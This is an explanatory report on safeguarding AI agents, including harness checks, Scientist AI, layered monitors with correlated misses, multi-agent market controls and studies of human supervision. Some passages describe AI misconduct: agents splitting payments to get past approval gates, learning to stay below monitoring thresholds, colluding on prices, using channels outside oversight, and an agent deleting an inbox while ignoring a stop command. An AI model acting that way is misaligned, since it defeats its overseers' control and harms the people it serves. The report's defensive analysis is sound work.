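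Before any consequential action, the harness collects evidence from several sources. Ordinary software can check whether the agent has the authority to pay. An independent verifier can check that the account really belongs to the supplier, and a supervisory model can estimate what is likely to happen next. The harness then has five possible responses, which for the invoice might look like this:

- **Permit:** send the payment, because an employee has already confirmed the new account.
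- **Add controls:** send one euro first and hold the rest until the supplier reports that it has arrived.
- **Ask for a new plan:** return the proposal to the agent, which must first contact the supplier at an address on file.
- **Escalate:** pass the decision and the evidence to a person.
- **Fall back:** leave the invoice unpaid and keep the old account details.

A gate that can only allow or block will be wrong fairly often here, because most new account numbers are legitimate but a few are fraudulent. The three middle responses let the company learn more before it commits to either choice.

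The architecture can also be nested, because Lu and Bengio treat the boundary of the system as relative. In their view, a company can buy an agent that comes with a harness and safeguards, treat the package as one component, and build another set of checks around it. The outer checks can use only the information the package exposes about its workings.

Companies already use many of these pieces separately, including permissions, sandboxes, fixed rules, classifiers and logs. But Lu and Bengio present the complete architecture as a design and report no trial of it. They also don't specify how the harness should weigh conflicting evidence. For example, the deployer must decide in advance which result prevails if the account numbers don't match but the supervisory model estimates a 2% risk of fraud.

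### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Most supervisory models today come from the same kind of training as the agents they check, so it is unclear whether they can be trusted more than the agents. Lu and Bengio would prefer to use Scientist AI, a system under development at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded. He therefore has a stake in the proposal, although the architecture would also work with other supervisory models.

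The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The Predictor has no task to complete. Any planning happens in separate code that people can inspect.

Two features of its training are meant to keep it honest. The first is that the training data is sorted into facts and claims. Direct measurements and proofs count as facts, while almost everything else enters only as a record that someone said it. The note on the invoice would become "the sender wrote that the supplier has changed banks", and the Predictor would assign a probability to whether the supplier really has.

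The second feature is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor rewarded for the effects of its forecasts might similarly learn to steer events. Without that reward, the Predictor can still forecast what an action would cause.

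As a guardrail, the Predictor compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance of a loss to fraud if the company pays and a 1% chance if it waits. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.01, so paying multiplies the odds of a loss by about 25. The guardrail compares the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 3.2, with a threshold that people have set. A threshold of 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold increase in the odds, would block the payment.

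Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data equally well, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the greatest factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

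The result is reassuring only if *R* and *C* are small enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to understate risks across many questions in a coordinated, consistent way, and random errors rarely form such a pattern. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in the training favours harmful effects. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes the experiments that would test the assumptions.

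One objection is that a sufficiently capable system might develop a hidden goal even though nobody rewarded it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would either show up in the system's explanations or require a sustained pattern of errors, which training penalises. They concede that some of what the system has learned may be impossible to put into words and so could be missing from its explanations.

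The proof also gives little assurance in the purchasing example. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, but one wrong estimate is enough to lose €4,800. It doesn't cover unintentional mistakes or prompt injection. LawZero argues that hidden instructions should have little effect on the Predictor, which would register them only as words somebody wrote, but the paper leaves defences against such attacks to future work. Even a complete success would show only that the Predictor has no hidden agenda, so a company would still need evidence that it is good at recognising fraud.

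Nobody can yet use Scientist AI for this purpose. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting facts and claims must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the guardrail will be the first use.

### Which requirements can become runtime checks?

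A company that adopts a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 has to turn broad aims into particular safeguards. Koch, an independent researcher, warns that an organisation can satisfy such a framework while its agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls. His method begins by taking one aim from the standard or from company policy and rewriting it as a control with seven parts. For the changed bank details, the result could be:

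| Part | Symbol | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | *a* | The purchasing agent |
| Type of action | *x* | Send a payment |
| What it affects | *r* | The company's bank account |
| Condition | *φ* | An employee has confirmed the destination account |
| Decision | *δ* | Allow if so, otherwise escalate |
| Evidence | *ε* | A signed record of the check and its result |
| Owner | *o* | The head of purchasing |

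The next step is to judge whether software can enforce the control while the agent is working. Koch's criteria favour a runtime check when the harm must be prevented because it is hard to undo, when the software can observe everything it needs, and when the rule is precise and requires little social or ethical judgement. The outcome should also be easy to record and attribute. The bank-details control does well on all of these criteria.

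Koch then assigns each control to one or more layers: the organisation's aims and thresholds, the design of the system, runtime checks, or assurance through audits and reviews. Ambiguous and high-impact decisions go to a person by default. Finally, every control needs named evidence and an owner. Koch applies the method to five requirements for a purchasing agent, with €5,000 as an illustrative limit:

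| Requirement | Suitability for a runtime check | Where Koch places it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | Design, plus a check against the supplier list |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Runtime approval gate |
| The agent can use only the systems it needs | High to medium | Design, plus checks on particular tools |
| The ranking of suppliers is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design, audit and human review of exceptions |
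| Staff can trace and replay every change | Medium to high | Runtime logging, plus later review |

The fourth row shows why some requirements are hard to automate. Software can check whether a supplier is on a list, but there is no agreed definition of "fair" for it to apply before each order. If a firm replaced "fair" with a simple rule, such as rotating orders between suppliers, it would be enforcing a different requirement.

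This problem can affect the precise rules too. The fraudulent invoice would satisfy the first two requirements in the table, because the supplier is on the approved list and €4,800 is below the limit. The first rule is meant to ensure that money goes only to businesses the company trusts, but the check covers the supplier's identifier, not the account. One of Koch's criteria for evaluating controls is whether a control has kept the meaning of the aim or narrowed it into something misleading. Another is whether it can follow a sequence of actions. An agent could get round the approval gate by splitting a €9,000 purchase into two orders that each pass the check.

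Koch has not tested the method on working agents, and he relied on public summaries of the ISO standards rather than their full text. The method is most useful in design meetings, where it requires a company to specify who owns each control and what evidence the control will leave, but it can't identify controls the company has overlooked.

### When many agents interact

Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, and the purchasing agent delegates the work to one agent that reads invoices and another that makes payments. The invoice agent extracts the new account number and passes it to the payment agent as a plain field in a form. Each agent has done its job correctly, but the handover left out the suspicious note that might have revealed the fraud.

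A group of agents can fail without any of them sending a faulty message. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. A monitor that reads the agents' messages would not detect this.

The paper addresses the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first emerge from many narrower agents that pool their skills. Its safeguards also suit ordinary groups of agents. It proposes placing agents in a controlled market protected by four layers of safeguards.

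**Market design** sets the rules for how agents deal with each other. Every agent has a digital identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legally responsible owner. A supplier's agent would sign any change of bank details, so a criminal would need the supplier's secret key as well as a convincing letter to fake one. Agents that take on risky work would deposit money and lose it if an independent overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers would respond to warning signs such as a surge in transactions. They might slow a few agents at first and, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity until someone had analysed the cause.

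Each agent must meet **baseline agent safety** requirements before joining a group. It must resist manipulation, run in its own sandbox and obey an external stop command. Stopping an agent is harder in a group because the command has to reach every task the agent has delegated to others.

The **monitoring and oversight** layer looks for patterns across the market, such as money moving in circles between supposedly independent agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want the triggers to change and stay hidden from the agents. Human overseers would have authority to investigate and intervene.

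**Regulatory mechanisms** come from outside the market and include legal liability, common standards and insurance. An insurer could charge more to cover an agent with weak controls, or refuse to cover it and so keep it out of markets that require insurance.

Tomašev and colleagues identify several weaknesses in their own design. An agent is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but each connection that lets it do so is also a route for harm. They would like people to verify an agent's outputs before they take effect, but acknowledge that there may be too many interactions to do this. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so agents with fewer checks could drive out safer ones unless buyers pay extra for certified safety. Finally, anyone who took control of the central infrastructure could switch the safeguards off or use them against others.

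A more basic difficulty is that the proposal works only for dealings that pass through the market. Agents in a controlled market might find a channel outside it, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board, and most agents now deal with each other over the open internet, where nobody runs the market.

The paper describes many of its measures as not yet fully developed in practice. Even the proof of who authorised what is incomplete. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another, works well for a single handover but can't link several into a chain. If the purchasing agent delegates to a payment agent, which uses another company's agent to reach the bank, no deployed standard lets the bank verify the whole chain back to the person who approved the purchase.

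## How much protection do several layers add?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". To work out how much protection each of the purchasing agent's safeguards adds, the company needs to know how often each one misses an action it should catch and how often several miss the same action.

### Independent and shared misses

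Suppose a fixed rule, a classifier and an AI reviewer each miss one harmful action in ten. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ stand for a miss by each of them, the chance that all three miss is

P(M₁ and M₂ and M₃) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(M₂ | M₁) is how often the classifier misses the actions that the rule has already missed. The formula always holds. If the misses are independent, every factor equals the layer's ordinary miss rate of 10%, and the product is 0.1%.

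But the actions that get past the rule are not a random sample, and if they are also harder than average for the classifier, it will miss more than 10% of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%, so nine of them add no protection.

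For cases in between, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that it splits each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest strike each component separately. If *n* layers each miss a proportion *p* of harmful actions, the chance that they all miss is roughly

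β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and a fifth of each layer's misses come from a shared cause, that cause alone lets 0.2 × 10% = 2% of harmful actions through all three. The other misses, 8% per layer, coincide in all three layers about 0.05% of the time. The total is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% that would get through independent layers.

| Layers, each missing 10% | No shared cause | β = 5% | β = 20% |
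|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% |
| Four | 0.01% | 0.51% | 2.00% |

In the last column, a fourth layer adds almost no protection, while halving β would lower the figure for three layers to about 1.1%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, also concludes for particle physics that even a small shared cause can be the main source of risk when the separate failures are rare.

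A β of 20% would be high for machinery. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the component. They also note that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and that the model assumes a shared cause always disables every component. This is too pessimistic when the cause affects only some of them.

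### What makes AI safeguards fail together

Engineers look for coupling factors, the properties that expose several components to the same problem. Rausand and Lundteigen's list for machinery includes shared design, software, staff, procedures and location, and most of the list also applies to agents.

The most obvious reason layers might fail together is that they share a model, because wording that fools the agent may also fool a monitor built on the same one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software development, where one kind of model may write the code, defend it and test it, leaving some defects that no stage is well placed to catch.

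Safeguards that have nothing else in common can all fail if they rely on the same faulty data. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss self-driving cars in which a separate safety system relies on the main system's picture of the road. If that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the safety system can't protect them. A fraudulent payment will likewise pass both a fixed rule and a careful employee's review if both check it against a supplier file that the criminal has already altered.

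Shared infrastructure matters because a layer can only check what reaches it. Claude Code's harness never sent file edits to its classifier, so adding two more classifiers in the same position would not have caught the risky edits. Shared assumptions can also make layers fail together, as when Anthropic and Irregular both assumed the test machines were offline. Dung and Mai add that many safety techniques are expensive or reduce performance, so a developer unwilling to accept these drawbacks may weaken all of them at once. They compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI and tentatively concluded that many would fail under the same conditions, though their analysis is theoretical.

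Two systems that share no code or data might also both misread a situation because it is hard. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, and they doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

### Measured evidence

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 fixed rules and four AI judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 59 of the 560, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about six actions would have got past both judges, but 29 did. Each judge therefore missed 49% of the actions that the other had missed, compared with 10.5% overall. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 46%.

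The fixed rules did slightly worse on their own, missing 13.4% of the 560 actions. But the rules missed only seven (12%) of the 59 actions that got past one of these judges, which is about the rate expected if their misses were independent of the judge's.

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that a stack is worth:

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*)

Here *P* is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. By this measure, the three layers with a β of 20% are worth about 1.7. Any two of Yang's judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth about 1.65. The rules plus one judge were worth roughly two. (These figures count an action as missed if the judge only referred it to a person.)

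A layer's own accuracy did not reliably predict how much protection it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Miss rates also depended on whether referrals to a human reviewer counted as catches. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if they did and 9.8% if they didn't, so much of its apparent accuracy depended on human review, which the experiment did not include.

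Yang's result is good news for fixed rules, but it has limits. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud-related actions they were not written for. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade them, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Yang also tried to show statistically that the rules and judges fail independently, but could establish only that any dependence was too weak to detect. Layered safeguards can do worse against a determined attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a stack under attack let through more than separate tests of its layers had predicted, and wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests instead of the predicted 60%.

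### What diversity can do

In the comparisons with reliable records, Yang found no clear benefit from using judges from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues offer a likely reason in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A panel can therefore provide much less independent information than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

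Most of the models Kim and colleagues tested are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the trend with accuracy continues, they will share more of the mistakes that remain.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the tool, the model and the programming language. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric error, drawing the circle through three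 points when the task called for the smallest circle that encloses them.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, which two sound programs easily outvote. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

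*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents within the law, spreads its safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. Yang's results support using different mechanisms, but that may not be enough if the layers receive the same information. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small detector trained to recognise when an agent is about to leak data, and found no detectable gain from adding a lightweight text check on the same input. For the purchasing agent, a phone call to the supplier probably adds more protection than a second model reading the invoice.

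Diversity also has drawbacks. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because varied equipment is more complex and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. A deployer also may not get the variety it pays for. In Yang's study, a provider ran a different model version from the one requested in 50 of one judge's 112 batches. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate full independence. Testers can gain modest confidence in it, or find signs that it is missing, as Yang did using 560 harmful actions.

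### False alarms

Extra layers also interrupt more harmless work. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Because harmful actions are rare, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly.

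If any one of three such layers can raise an alarm, they will catch nearly everything, but their false alarms add up to almost 30,000. Staged review works the other way round. A second check examines only the actions that the first has flagged, and a person is alerted only if both checks object. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
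|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Any of three monitors | Almost 10 | 29,700 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Two checks in sequence | 8.1 | 100 | 1 in 13 |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms but raises the expected number of missed actions from 1 to 1.9. In practice it would remove fewer false alarms, because the two checks often flag the same harmless actions. If the second check removed only 80% of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain.

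Anthropic's two-stage classifier made the same tradeoff, with more misses but far fewer false alarms. At the final false-alarm rate gu-log reported, it would still needlessly stop about 4,000 of every million harmless actions.

Flagging a small share of actions can also interrupt a large share of tasks. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, a threshold meant to flag 5% of an agent's calls flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes. The figure would have been 69% if flags were independent, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes. An operator who halts a task at the first flag should therefore set the threshold by the share of tasks it flags.

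IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. Reviewers can handle that number, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

### Complacency and complexity

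An extra layer can make people less careful with the others. A manager who knows that three checks will follow may grant an agent broad access without much thought. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. As Rasmussen observed, nobody sees an immediate effect when one of several barriers weakens.

Whether this outweighs the benefit of the layer depends on how often the layers fail together. Suppose a company adds a fourth layer to three that each miss 10%, and everyone relaxes until all four miss 15%. If the misses are independent, the company is still safer, because the joint miss rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. With a β of 20%, the joint miss rate rises from about 2% to 3%, so adding the fourth layer makes the company less safe.

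The other half of the objection is that layers interact. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst accidents came from unexpected interactions between parts that each worked as specified. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents". Redundant parts also need something to combine their results, and that can fail too. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept switching between sensors and changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, so it never established where she was heading.

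Safety engineers design the layers as a whole and don't require the same kind of protection from each. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems in a nuclear power station. The control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops it if it leaves that range. Only the shutdown system has to meet the station's safety target. The other two make shutdowns rare, which matters because a shutdown is disruptive and expensive. The safety argument doesn't multiply their failure rates together, so it still holds if they fail together, provided the shutdown system doesn't share the cause.

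Bloomfield and Rushby propose further runtime checks for early warning signs, which would partly address complacency. If the company counts the bad payments that reach its last check, it can see the earlier checks weakening before it loses any money.

For the purchasing agent, the bottom layer could be a daily spending limit at the bank that no agent can change. It would cap the total loss even if every other layer failed at once, though it would not stop the €4,800 fraud. This approach works only when simple equipment can measure the danger and there is a safe state to return to. Simple equipment can't detect harms such as a misleading email or a biased choice of supplier, so for these the company has to rely on the upper layers, including the people who review the agent's work.

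## What can human supervisors catch, and what do they miss?

People can supervise the purchasing agent at several points. An employee can approve each payment before the harness sends it (a human in the loop), or watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong (a human on the loop). An accountant can review the week's payments on Friday, or a second model can read everything and pass the doubtful cases to a person. In recent experiments, people often missed the problems that this kind of supervision is meant to catch.

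### Four ways to supervise an agent

Approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, because the employee decides before the money leaves the company's account. But the employee sees one action at a time, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A request to pay €4,800 to a familiar supplier looks fine unless the screen also shows that the account number is new. Other requests are hard to judge even when the employee reads them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, where approving one short command authorises whatever code the script contains.

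Watching an agent live lets it keep working, but the supervisor has to notice a problem in time to act. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed a student who scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

Reviewing actions in batches is better for finding patterns than for finding single mistakes. If an accountant checks a random 5% of payments, the sample has a 5% chance of including a given fraudulent payment. If the company has paid the same fraudster ten times, the chance of including at least one of those payments is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but the money may be gone by the time the accountant checks.

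In AI-aided review, people check only the cases that a model escalates, so a lot depends on how well it picks them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems that were almost equally accurate working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 400 payments a day, that would mean 157 reviews for the first system and 118 for the second.

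| Mode | What it needs most | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The context of the action, and time to read it | Dangers that look routine, especially late in a long series |
| Live watching | A clear view of the work and a fast way to stop it | Anything quick, or anything after a long quiet spell |
| Review in batches | Complete records and a way to reverse mistakes | Single errors outside the sample |
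| Review aided by AI | A model that escalates the right cases | Whatever the model lets through |

Many people combine these modes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers who use software agents also set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent, so some of their supervision happens before there is anything to review. They also take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

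### What a supervisor needs

Gaube and colleagues divide supervised work into two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who work with it and the rules they follow. For an agent that pays a company's suppliers, these are the payments, the agent, the buyers who use it and the company's purchasing policy. The oversight layer contains the job of reducing risk, the people assigned to it, their tools and the organisation that gives them time and duties. One person can belong to both layers, such as a buyer who uses the agent and also corrects its mistakes.

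Overseers work in a loop. They gather information from the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and watch the effect. An overseer who can't solve a problem passes it on, perhaps to a developer who can retrain the system.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which someone has to pick out a meaningful cue from a lot of irrelevant information. For the €4,800 invoice, the software has to show the reviewer the old account number. The reviewer then needs enough time to notice the difference and enough knowledge of fraud to see why it matters.

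A reviewer who recognises the problem needs the authority to hold the payment and a control that works before the bank sends it. They must also be willing to use that control. Productivity targets may reward staff for accepting the agent's proposals quickly, so that holding a payment counts against the reviewer.

A supervisor who sees a problem and has the authority to intervene still needs a stop control that works when the agent ignores instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

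Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on four cases, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In a case about hiring, the template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template is useful for finding gaps in a design, but a company can't use it to predict how many errors its overseers will catch.

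### When supervision is not possible

Gaube and colleagues call all of this "oversight". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that laws and standards use "oversight" and "control" loosely, and they separate the two. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during the agent's work, as a spending limit or an approval gate does. Oversight, such as the accountant's Friday review, takes place afterwards or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. They call the two together "supervision".

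They also count live watching as active oversight, and argue that it can prevent harm only by triggering a control. Whether something counts as oversight or control depends partly on how it is described, since an inspector at the end of a production line could be seen as part of the line or as an outside check on it. It is important that the company states which method it relies on for each risk.

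Manheim and Homewood describe several situations in which supervision may not be meaningful:

- The system acts faster than a person can react. Their example is the control of a car's fuel injection.
- Nobody understands the effects well enough to judge them. They put live approval of code changes in complex software in this group, because even the developers often can't foresee what a change will do.
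- Nobody can reverse the harm, and the only review comes afterwards.
- Nobody anticipated the danger, so there is no limit to enforce and no sign to look for.

Supervision can also stop working when a system is used in a new way. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, and that safeguard disappears if someone uses the car to transport children.

Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers and deployers to argue, for each risk, that their supervision is sufficient. Saying that a human is in the loop doesn't establish this. If a company can't make that argument for payments that settle instantly, it has to rely on technical limits or keep the agent away from such payments.

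### What people catch in experiments

Yan tested three ways of supervising an AI agent on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. In one group, every action needed the participant's approval. In another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

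| Arrangement | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model screens first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The screening model escalated all seven overreaching actions, so every miss in its group was a human decision. Participants in that group approved the actions 46% of the time. Those who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

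Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. Among the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes that group's poor result a little less certain.

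Anthropic ran a more direct test of attention. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also added very little to the classifier. They stopped six of the 116 commands it allowed, when about 16 would be expected if their misses were independent of the classifier's. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

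Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention under repeated requests. However, those who get through 50 prompts may be people who click through quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so 13.6% is probably too low for people guarding something they care about. In its March account of auto mode, Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably worse for anyone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment measured routine clicking, so it is much weaker evidence about an engineer who sets aside an hour to examine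 one database change.

Yet people can miss errors even when they look carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 Python programmers to each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the provided checks in two, and in the other two passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

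Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it appeared in sessions of only six tasks.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that using agents a lot doesn't by itself teach people to check them.

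Time also seemed to matter. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. But they also spent a larger share of the time not typing on the successful tasks (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their visible activity could easily conclude that the careful ones were idle.

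### What users do with real agents

People who use Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate doesn't show how much attention they pay, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were dangerous. The number of users who arrange to avoid the prompts is better evidence of inattention. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed altogether.

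*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for an informed decision (some reports had both problems). Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often review fails.

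Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and skipping review under deadline pressure. Several had also seen agents do more than asked while staying within the permitted workspace. No permission prompt would catch that, because the agent already had permission to work there.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4% of sessions) than with manual approval (6.3%). This is consistent with the experiment with the paid testers. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the figures can't show that manual approval caused the extra harm.

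People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes from the same data that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

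The reasons for interrupting support The Decoder's caution. The most common was that the agent needed missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons are mostly about getting the work done, and an interruption rate doesn't count dangers that nobody noticed.

### A reviewer's workload

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes 400 payments a day, of which 240 exceed €500 and 20 exceed €5,000, the limit in Koch's example. The reviewer's daily load is

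*L* = *n* × *t*

where *n* is the number of payments that need approval and *t* is the time spent on each. Yan's participants who approved everything took 142 seconds over 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Comparing an invoice with the order, the delivery note and the supplier's file might take five minutes.

| Payments that need approval | Number a day | At 8 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
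|---|---|---|---|
| Above €500 | 240 | 32 minutes | 20 hours |
| Above €5,000 | 20 | Under 3 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

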